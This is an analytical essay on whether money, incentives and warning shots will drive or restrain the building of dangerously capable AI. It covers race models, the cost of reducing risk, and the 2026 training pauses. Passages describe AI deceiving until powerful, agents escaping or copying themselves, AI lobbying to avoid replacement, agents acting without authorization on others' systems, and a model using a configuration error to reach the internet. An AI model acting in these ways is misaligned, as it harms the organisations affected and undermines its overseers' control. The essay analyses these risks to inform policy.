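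Epoch AI was right that no physical limit would stop scaling in the years just after 2024, but fourfold growth until 2030 now looks optimistic. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also argues that the trends can continue, and lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not. The shortages also partly protect investors, because scarce chips earn high rents. If supply caught up with demand, companies that had borrowed to buy chips at high prices would be in trouble.

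### Whether states would pay instead

Governments might step in if private investors withdrew, but so far they have spent far less. The four largest firms spend about $2 billion a day. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories, about 20 days of that spending. Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that President Trump announced in January 2025, relies on private money. China gave the third phase of its national chip fund 344 billion yuan in 2024, about 24 days of the four firms' spending, though its local governments and state banks also support the industry in ways that are harder to count. The European Commission said in February 2025 that it would mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres, but it expected companies to supply most of the total.

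Gulf states have additional money ready to invest. Tom's Hardware lists MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, among the expected participants in OpenAI's funding round, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up its own AI company, Humain, in 2025. The states that own these funds also want a return, so they might lose interest at the same time as private investors. A fall in oil prices would leave them with less to spend.

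State money on this scale could not replace private investment in data centres as a whole, but a government that wanted dangerously capable AI might only need to fund one large project and could let the rest of the industry shrink. A rich state could afford a $200 billion supercomputer. The United States spent more than $250 billion in today's money on the Apollo programme, and its defence budget is now close to $1 trillion a year. China could also afford such a project, but several European countries would have to share the cost. A slump would make the project cheaper, since chips and engineers would be easier to get.

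Governments that could afford to fund AI after investors withdraw may still choose not to. Vamvakidis and Wu note that governments' own borrowing costs have risen. In the United States, the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Kommersant expects this to limit the administration's ability to start large new spending programmes. It would also be awkward to ask voters to pay for data centres that investors had abandoned. A government would probably do so only if it saw AI as a military necessity. The investment assumption is therefore weakest if AI looks both unprofitable and strategically unimportant, but AI could look unprofitable and still seem strategically important.

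### Railways, fibre and the AI winters

Mint cites the economist Carlota Perez, who holds that with every major technology, finance first runs ahead of actual use, then there is usually a crash, and then use spreads through the economy. In Britain, the railway mania of the 1840s ruined most of its investors but left a 6,000-mile network. Railway investment peaked at about 7% of national income in 1847. The four largest technology firms are spending the equivalent of a little over 2% of American national income, so today's boom is not obviously too large for an economy to sustain.

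Railway track lasts for decades, however, while an AI chip may be out of date in five years. If data centres stood idle for that long after a crash, the buildings and power connections would still be useful but most of the computing equipment would not. A more important difference for catastrophe arguments is that a railway was valuable as soon as trains ran on it, and could change the economy without investors paying for a better one. Cheap computing left over from a crash would help existing AI to spread, but somebody would still have to pay to develop the more capable systems that most catastrophe arguments are about.

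The dot-com boom ended with a 78% fall in the Nasdaq Composite between March 2000 and October 2002. Telecom companies that had laid optical fibre across the United States went bankrupt, and their cheap bandwidth helped later internet businesses. Many companies in that boom had little income, whereas today's largest builders are highly profitable. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), seven large technology companies made a combined net profit of about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But some of their profits depend on the current boom. Marks pointed out that Alphabet and Amazon had recorded $151 billion of investment gains in the second quarter, mostly from stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX.

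AI has also lost funding before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the field's lack of results in a report for the British government's science funders, and Britain ended most of its support for AI research. The American military research agency DARPA made cuts at about the same time. Money returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. These were expensive to maintain and failed in unfamiliar situations, and the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987. Researchers call these two slumps AI winters.

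The AI winters are the closest precedent in subject but a poor match financially. AI then depended on a few government agencies and a small market, so a handful of officials could cut off much of its money. Today many thousands of companies pay for it. A new winter could be worse in one way, though, because it would probably also slow the improvement of chips. In the 1970s and 1980s computers kept getting faster because people bought them for other purposes, but AI now accounts for much of the demand for advanced chips.

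Research continued through both AI winters. Backpropagation, which is still used to train neural networks, became popular in 1986, shortly before the second winter. Railways and the internet also recovered from their crashes, which suggests that a collapse in AI investment would last years rather than centuries. But people tend to choose precedents from technologies that eventually succeeded. No airline has flown passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003, and nobody walked on the Moon in the fifty years after 1972, although both were possible. Supersonic flight had too few paying customers, and the Moon landings lost their political purpose. AI already has far more customers than Concorde did, so demand would have to fall a long way for AI to become a similar case.

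### Signs that investment is failing

A fall in share prices is weak evidence that investment will fall short, because companies can keep building despite it. Alphabet's shares lost 13% after its third-quarter results, yet it still planned to spend more in 2027. Cuts in capital expenditure are better evidence if they result from a lack of customers or credit. Microsoft's $5 billion reduction doesn't meet that condition, because the capacity it wanted arrived late. If several of the largest builders lowered their spending plans for two or three quarters in a row while chips and power were available, it would be hard to explain except as a loss of confidence in the investment.

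Total revenue across developers is a better measure than any one company's, because one company can stall while another takes its customers. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn would matter much more if Anthropic's had also stopped growing. Chip rental prices are another useful sign. In early December The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Rates for older chips fall whenever better ones arrive, so falling rates and idle machines would be more worrying if they involved the newest chips. Other signs would be developers cancelling or renegotiating their computing commitments, or lenders refusing to refinance developers' debts.

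The most direct evidence that investment had fallen short would come from the largest training runs and the research behind them. If total spending on data centres halved, investors could lose a lot of money, but the investment assumption in a catastrophe argument could still hold if the largest run kept growing. The assumption would fail if developers could still buy the chips and power they needed but stopped training larger models for several years and dismissed many of their researchers, and no government took over the work.

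## The case that companies and states have reason to hold back

A company might have the money and the methods to build dangerously capable AI and still decide against it. Carlsmith's premise about incentives rests mainly on how useful such systems would be, while the case for restraint rests on the harm they could do to the people who build them. An executive whose AI system killed everyone would die too, and a government that lost its power to AI would be no better off than if a foreign army had conquered it. Decision-makers who understand the danger should therefore want to avoid it.

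Companies and states could hold back in two ways. They could refuse to develop very capable systems, which would lower P(B), the probability that someone builds dangerous AI. Or they could develop such systems but limit what the systems can do in the world, which would lower P(C | B), the probability of catastrophe once the AI exists. Only a refusal to develop would make the incentive assumption false, but limiting what the systems can do might prevent a catastrophe just as well.

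### Control as a condition of profit

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that companies will keep AI under control because poorly controlled AI would be "too error prone to make business sense". They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but for the same reason they doubt that anyone will give AI systems enough power to cause a catastrophe.

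Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and the owner would immediately shut it down and have it redesigned. They expect a system without common sense to fail long before it could do much harm, because organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones.

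They admit companies can't have a person approve every action, because the approval would become a formality or less careful rivals would win. They expect companies to use faster methods, such as audits, monitoring, restricted access to sensitive data, and circuit breakers that stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) are less hopeful in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They think even a firm that wants to keep some decisions for its own staff may have to hand those decisions to AI, because competitors that do so will be faster and cheaper.

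The best evidence that safety is good for business comes from self-driving cars. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and the company had to sell it. They think Waymo did better partly because it was cautious. But a handful of companies is a small sample, and officials took away Cruise's licence, so market forces alone did not cause its failure.

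In other industries, companies did compete by neglecting safety. Narayanan and Kapoor mention American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats and mines. Companies there could leave workers and customers to bear the cost of accidents, and the races ended when regulation shifted that cost to the companies. Social media is less encouraging because researchers still disagree about what harm recommendation algorithms do, whereas people can usually tell whose product failed when a car hits someone. Social media companies have therefore had less reason to make their algorithms safe.

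The risk of a catastrophe would be hard to detect in advance. Customers quickly abandon a system that ruins one task in a hundred, but one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster each year would seem faultless in almost every year, so they would see no reason to leave. The problem is worse if a system behaves well until it has enough power to stop doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by examining a system's internals and using other AI to catch the deception. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects their view that control is enough without also giving AI the right goals.

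Insurers have similar interests to customers. Because they pay for a developer's failures, they will charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. But insurance creates this pressure only for losses that are common enough to price and small enough for insurers to pay. If a company worth $1 trillion did $20 trillion of damage, its shareholders could lose at most $1 trillion. Liability would therefore give them and their insurers a reason to worry about only a small part of the harm.

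Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge exceptions. A company might be so large that its failure would bring down civilisation, or an obscure user's AI agent might escape and copy itself. They also leave out military AI, because its capabilities are secret and its dynamics are different. These are close to the cases that worry people who make catastrophe arguments, so the essay is more convincing about ordinary accidents than about catastrophes.

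Their argument about states has the same limit. A government that lets companies use unsafe AI mostly harms its own citizens, so it has no obvious reason to compete with other governments to loosen safety rules. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not unsafe nuclear power stations, and public fear of accidents held nuclear power back. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly argues that what a country gains from AI is whatever remains after the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. This is a good reason for a government to be careful with AI in hospitals or power grids, but a weaker reason to give up a system that might decide a war.

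### What a society should pay to reduce the risk

If a catastrophe would be so harmful, people should be willing to pay a lot to make it less likely. The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimated how much. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head (about $85,000).

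Jones then asks how much of its income a society should spend on reducing the risk. His baseline assumptions are:

- The chance that AI causes human extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything to prevent it, and people will find out after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The remaining life of an average American is worth about 180 years of consumption today, or about 120 after allowing for the ten-year wait.
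- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

If society spends a share s of GDP in each of the ten years, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(10s).

Each extra dollar spent on reducing the risk removes less of it than the one before, and giving up consumption hurts more as people have less of it. The best share of GDP to spend is the one at which another dollar would do as much good spent on reducing the risk as on consumption. Jones finds that this share is 15.8% a year, or about $13,400 per American. Spending that much would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk were half as large, the best share would be 8.3%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best share rises to 29.5%.

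Nobody knows the right values for these assumptions, so Jones ran the calculation 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0% to 2% for the initial risk. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in about a third, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where he teaches, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

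A small chance of death can justify a large willingness to pay, even without any special concern for the distant future. Whether the spending would work is much more doubtful. Nobody has spent a year's GDP on AI safety, so no data support the assumption that this would remove half of the removable risk. The economist Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, adds that the expert surveys behind estimates of the risk may be framed in a biased way, and that it's unclear what the money would buy. He also notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect AI development itself, which makes it hard to treat safety as a separate purchase.

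Jones assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. Growiec and Prettner allow for the choice not to develop it. They find that a planner acting for all of humanity would also spend a great deal to avoid extinction, and might give up the most powerful AI if the risk couldn't be reduced to zero. The planner would accept the risk only if greater wealth could keep making people better off without limit.

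### The private share of a shared loss

No planner makes these decisions, and Jones's figures show how far a decision-maker's interests can differ from everyone else's. At his valuation, a 1% risk of extinction costs the roughly 340 million people in the United States $34 trillion in total, but only $100,000 each. An executive who expects to gain more than $100,000 by going ahead has a selfish reason to take the risk. A rich founder might value his own life a hundred times as highly and still find $10 million small compared with what he could earn. Nearly all of the cost falls on other people, which economists call an externality.

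AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) makes this argument with two examples. In one, a person can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or use an AI lawyer for $100. The person believes that such AI systems have bad motives and are gradually taking power away from humanity, and they care about this. But one more customer adds very little to the problem, so they use the AI lawyer and save $9,900.

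The other example is closer to the decisions a frontier developer faces. A person can deploy the largest model so far or try to call off the project. They believe that a model will threaten humanity at some scale, but they think there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. They value the future of humanity a lot, but less than ten times as much as their own career. To them, the expected loss from going ahead is therefore less than a tenth of a career, and stopping the project would damage their career by more than that.

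AI Impacts adds that each person's restraint achieves less if others will go ahead anyway. If there is a 90% chance that a rival will soon deploy an equally dangerous model, holding back prevents only a tenth of the risk but does the same damage to the person's career. If everyone reasons this way, they may all deploy systems that each would have rejected if the choice had been theirs alone.

The argument is strongest for a risk that is small, uncertain or decades away. It gets weaker as the danger grows, because few people would accept a 50% chance of dying next year for any amount of money, so valuations based on small risks don't apply. Self-interest is most likely to stop the people in charge when a catastrophe looks probable and close. It protects much less against a series of 1% risks, even though 70 of them would add up to about a 50% chance of catastrophe.

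### What competition does to safety

Competition gives companies and states another reason to take risks they would rather avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

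A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing its own. The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own:

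1. All teams choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n.
2. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ.
3. The team also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n.
4. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

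The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams and more enmity both increase it. A larger μ reduces it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. With five teams and full enmity, raising μ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. If μ is close to zero, the teams take no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when μ is 2.

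| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about teams' capabilities tends to make a race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, because a rival close behind could overtake it by cutting safety slightly. A team that knows nothing about its position has less to gain from cutting safety, because doing so probably won't change who wins. But if capability matters little and enmity is low, public information can be safer than private information, where each team knows only its own capability. And when information is private and capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because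 only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

The model shows the direction of each factor's effect, but its percentages aren't forecasts. It leaves out customers, insurers and regulators, and assumes that one winner takes everything. Full enmity also seems too strong an assumption for most companies, since their directors would surely rather lose a market than die.

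In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Here too, more firms make the race faster and more dangerous. Above a critical number, each firm keeps racing even though it would expect to be better off if nobody could ever build general AI. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

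They also find that giving each firm more resources always brings general AI sooner. This makes the AI more dangerous if there are many firms, but safer if there are few, because they spend some of the extra money on precautions. So a fall in investment that affected only a few large developers could delay dangerous AI but make catastrophe more likely once it arrived.

### An example with two players

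An invented game shows how the choice to race can depend on the size of the risk. Two developers each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 60. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 50. Each developer that races adds p to the chance of a disaster that lowers each developer's payoff by 220, so the chance is p with one racer and 2p with two. The table gives the expected payoffs.

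| p | Both hold back | Only one races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 each | 78 for the racer, −22 for the other | 6 each |
| 20% | 60 each | 56 for the racer, −44 for the other | −38 each |
| 30% | 60 each | 34 for the racer, −66 for the other | −82 each |

At 10%, racing is better whatever the other developer does, since it yields 78 rather than 60 if the other holds back and 6 rather than −22 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 6 each, although they would have got 60 each by holding back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At 30%, holding back is better whatever the other does, so both hold back without an agreement.

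When p is 20%, each developer does best by copying the other. If one holds back, the other gets 60 by holding back and 56 by racing. If one races, the other gets −38 by racing and −44 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. Racing dominates when p is below about 18.2%, and holding back dominates when p is above about 22.7%.

People who disagree about whether developers will hold back may disagree about p, the size of the prize, or how bad it is to lose. If a lone racer got 150 instead of 100, racing would dominate when p is 20%. A developer that holds back while the other races might also get −100 instead of 0. A government might feel this way about a rival gaining military supremacy. Mutual racing would then be stable even when p is 30%, because racing would give −82 and holding back would give −166.

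Trust matters most in the middle range. At 20%, a developer should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do the same. Two developers that both want restraint could therefore still race because neither trusts the other enough. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an international treaty on AI safety seemed "fanciful" to him. In this range, such pessimism about cooperation makes a race more likely.

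At 10%, trust would not be enough, because a developer certain that the other would hold back would still gain 18 by racing. If a regulator charged each racer 30, a lone racer would get 48 and two racers would get −24 each, so each developer would do better by holding back, whatever the other did. A rule that binds every company can therefore make each of them better off, which Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors think may explain why some AI executives call for regulation while they invest billions in going faster.

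### Whether AI is an arms race

Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts and main author of its page on incentives, has argued for years that AI need not be an arms race. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, starts with a game in which building weapons costs 1 unit and a player with more weapons than the other takes 10 units from it. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then changes the game so that everyone loses everything if anyone builds. Nobody has a reason to build in that game, even with a rival.

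Her third game lies between these extremes. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose 10 units, and otherwise they play the original arms race. A lone builder can expect −1 and the other player −10. If both build, each can expect −6, and if neither does, each gets 0. Each player does best by copying the other, as in the invented game at 20%.

The range in which copying is best is much wider in Grace's game. With her payoffs, building dominates if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and holding back dominates only if it is above 90%. The main reason is that a second builder adds no danger in her game, so a player whose rival is already building has little to lose by joining in. In the invented game, a second racer doubles the danger. The width of the range therefore depends largely on whether one reckless developer makes disaster about as likely as several would.

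Grace also models a case in which a player should spend everything on safety, even though the opponent is spending everything on speed and unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. Doing so cuts the player's chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, and only half of the benefit of the safety work goes to the opponent. But that gets the opponent halfway to full safety, which is worth more than the player's chance of winning with an unsafe system. The result also depends on other assumptions, including that the opponent would usually do something acceptable with safe AI. Grace says her models are flawed, and claims only that it is far from obvious whether a player should speed up or slow down.

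In *Time* in 2023, Grace compared AI developers to people on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but one is tempted to sprint because he thinks he can do it more safely than another, who might also sprint. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) adds that people can race without having a good reason to. Cities might hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, but that wouldn't mean the horses contained treasure.

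This is a good reply to anyone who justifies recklessness by saying that the race forces it on them. It is less useful for predicting whether someone will build dangerous AI, because developers who are wrong about their interests can still build it. It does suggest that better information might be enough to stop some of them. But players also have to be clear about whose interests are at stake, because a country might do best by holding back while its researchers and investors, who would get the fame and the money, do best by racing. Grace's arguments about private incentives and about arms races can therefore both be true.

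The usual theory of investment favours waiting when the outcome is very uncertain, since an investor who waits can learn more before committing money. Tan observes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are accelerating instead, although both acknowledge that AI could cause a global catastrophe. He models their behaviour as a preemption game, in which a player who waits may lose the prize to one who moves first.

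### When players misjudge the risk

Developers act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real one. Suppose p is 30% in the two-player game but both developers think it is 10%. Both race, expecting to get 6 each, but the true expected result is −82 each. If they had known the true risk, they would both have held back and got 60 each.

Overestimating the risk does no harm in this example. If p is really 10% and both think it is 30%, both hold back and get 60 each. With accurate beliefs, they would have raced and got 6 each. This assumes that both do better by holding back than by racing even when there is no risk. If holding back meant giving up cures for major diseases, overestimating the risk could be very harmful.

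One developer's mistake can also lead another to race, even if the other has judged the risk correctly. Suppose that p is really 20%, but one developer thinks it is 10% and races. The other knows the true risk, but with its rival racing, it gets −38 if it races and −44 if it holds back, so it races too. As Dung argued, the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one makes such a mistake.

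People who run AI companies may be especially likely to underestimate the risk of catastrophe. Those who think it is very high have a reason to leave or never to join, and those who stay can earn a great deal by believing it is low. But they know more about their systems than outsiders do, so their optimism might sometimes be right.

Even a correct belief that AI has become safer could leave developers worse off. If research reduced p from 30% to 10%, two well-informed developers would switch from holding back to racing. The total chance of disaster would rise from zero to 20%, and each developer's expected payoff would fall from 60 to 6. Safety research would avoid this result if it reduced p to nearly zero, or if the developers already had an enforceable agreement.

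## Whether warnings lead to restraint

If developers race partly because they underestimate the danger, seeing it clearly might stop them. In writing about AI, a "warning shot" is an accident or near-accident that shows a danger before it becomes irreversible. Other technologies have had warning shots, and AI has had some since the summer of 2026.

### How a ban could come about

Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity can survive for thousands of years, so the cultural plateau they describe needs an unusually durable ban. The mildest version would allow today's systems but forbid general AI, and people would argue about where general AI begins. A ban on machine learning, or on computer programming itself, would be clearer but would require giving up far more. Governments could enforce a ban by treaty or by controlling the scarce chips that large models need. A taboo like the one against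 human cloning could also make people less willing to break the ban.

Governments would agree to restraint only if their leaders thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and could find a way to stop together. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that reflection, accidents or persuasion by AI could bring them to that point.

Reflection could lead people to ban AI, as it arguably led them to end chattel slavery. Rulers might also ban AI to protect their own position. But reflection may not prompt action, because an argument rarely feels like an emergency. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in a 2024 interview that there was no emergency yet, just "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in".

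A stranger possibility is that future AI systems, not wanting to be replaced, will persuade people to ban the development of better ones. But a system that could change the policy of every major government would already have one of the dangerous abilities cited in arguments for catastrophe, so the ban might come too late.

Accidents could remove two obstacles to restraint by convincing people who had dismissed the danger and by giving governments a Schelling point, an option that parties settle on because it stands out to all of them. For example, if an AI system caused a disaster by using one particular ability, a ban on that ability would be an obvious thing to agree on.

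Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if an AI system clearly caused it, and if developers could not easily have prevented it by adjusting the system. But larger accidents are also less likely to happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of an accident that kills a thousand people, and a 5% chance that it would lead to a ban. This contributes 1.5 percentage points to the probability of a ban. A 2% chance of an accident that kills a million, with a 60% chance of a ban afterwards, contributes only 1.2 points. Near-accidents might also be enough, as might accidents faked by supporters of a ban.

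Even very large harms do not always lead to bans. Cappelen and colleagues note that air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, yet cars and most sources of air pollution remain legal.

In a reply to their paper, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh agrees that accidents are more promising than reflection but sees limits to both. Accidents give little warning of accumulative risks, in which AI gradually weakens the systems that society depends on. She compares this to the period before a financial crisis, when banks held less and less cash in reserve. As long as they could borrow from one another, no failure was bad enough to make governments tighten the rules. For such risks, regularly testing how well a system withstands shocks would be more useful than waiting for an accident.

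Vredenburgh's doubt about reflection concerns the precautionary principle, which roughly forbids policies that carry a high enough chance of very serious harm. The result depends on whether a government applies the principle to each decision separately or to many together. If the limit is a 5% chance of catastrophe, a new model that adds 0.1% is acceptable on its own, but a hundred such models would together bring the chance to about 9.5%. The principle doesn't specify which approach to use, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to take the short-term view, as they have with climate change.

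She also objects on moral grounds to relying on accidents. A regulator who kept safety rules loose, hoping a disaster would build support for a ban, would be using the victims merely as a means. But if nobody may bring about such an accident on purpose, humanity has to rely on luck for one that is severe enough to cause a ban but mild enough to survive.

### Five technologies that people held back

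The table compares five cases that people often cite as precedents.

| Technology | What stopped | For how long | Commercial demand | Military demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | Some experiments | About seven months, then strict rules for a few years | Low at first, high soon after | Some, in secret programmes |
| Human cloning | Attempts to produce cloned babies, as far as anyone knows | Since 1997 | Very low | Almost none |
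| Chemical weapons | Use in war, and later possession | Since 1925 and 1997, with breaches | None for the weapons themselves | Moderate |
| Airships | Passenger services | Since 1937 | Falling, because of aeroplanes | Low |
| Nuclear power | New reactors in some countries | Decades in some, not at all in others | High, but other fuels could replace it | High for submarines and weapons, which continued |

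Recombinant DNA is the most encouraging case for the hope that reflection will lead to restraint, because scientists stopped before anything had gone wrong. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows they did. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with rules that required stronger containment for riskier work. The US government issued its own rules in 1976 and had begun to relax them by 1979, as the accidents scientists had feared did not happen. By then companies were using the technique to make human insulin. The pause was easy partly because few people had money at stake in 1974. It also did not restrain the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which went on to use genetic engineering.

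The restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer, but hardly anyone wants a cloned child. Scientists needed 277 attempts to produce Dolly the sheep, whose birth they announced in 1997, so trying to clone a baby would be very dangerous, and most people who want children have other ways to have them. Dozens of countries have outlawed human cloning, but the underlying technique kept improving. Companies clone pets and livestock, and in 2018 Chinese researchers announced that they had cloned monkeys. People gave up one use of the technology while the capability advanced. The equivalent for AI would be banning autonomous weapons while continuing to train more powerful models.

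Armies wanted chemical weapons, though less once soldiers had gas masks and commanders had seen that the wind could blow the gas back. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use but allowed governments to keep making them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans possession and provides for inspections, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Italy, Iraq and Syria each used chemical weapons after accepting a ban on their use. A treaty that most governments obey most of the time has probably saved many lives, but it would be less reassuring if a single violation could cause a global catastrophe.

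The Hindenburg disaster, which Cappelen and colleagues write ended the development of airships, is a doubtful example of a warning leading to restraint. The fire killed 36 people in May 1937, yet Germany flew a sister ship until 1939 and the US Navy operated smaller airships until 1962. Aeroplanes, which were much faster, began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in 1939. The disaster probably hastened the end of passenger airships, which were already losing to aeroplanes.

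Nuclear power is a better example of a valuable technology that accidents held back. Cappelen and colleagues point out that nobody has built a nuclear plant from scratch in the United States since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, although it injured no one. But rising costs had led American utilities to cancel orders for several years before the accident. They later finished dozens of reactors they had already started, and two new ones opened beside older reactors in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. France brought about 50 reactors into service in the two decades after Three Mile Island. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while China was building many more. Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead, and their neighbours' reactors did not put them at a serious disadvantage.

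Cappelen and colleagues concede that no such case has lasted a thousand years. A more immediate problem is that none of them combined strong commercial and military demand with the lack of a good substitute, as advanced AI might. Five cases are too few to prove that restraint is impossible under those conditions, but they suggest that an AI accident is more likely to lead to a short pause, or to limits in some countries, than to a worldwide ban.

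### The pauses in AI training

Anthropic weakened its commitment to restraint shortly before events tested it. It had pledged in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it made the pledge conditional and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts roughly this behavior from a developer with a close rival.

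That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had acted on other organisations' computer systems without authorization. By the standards of Cappelen and colleagues, these incidents were weak warning shots. AI clearly caused them, and the companies admitted it, but the incidents were small and looked fixable, since the companies could blame faulty test environments and missing safeguards as well as the models.

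The companies responded with repairs and pauses. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI later said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had suspended one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning. Axios wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping" (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

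OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

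Both of OpenAI's pauses ended within weeks, once the company judged its repairs sufficient. That may have been the right response to a security problem, but it is different from deciding that a model is too capable to build.

Anthropic's next step went further because no accident forced it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long initial stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay of at least six weeks was meant mainly to allow time to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and improve its alignment, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic had also moved dozens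 of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The exact figure depends on a speculative model of how AI will speed up its own development, but a small effect is plausible because researchers can keep improving methods while they wait for the large run to begin.

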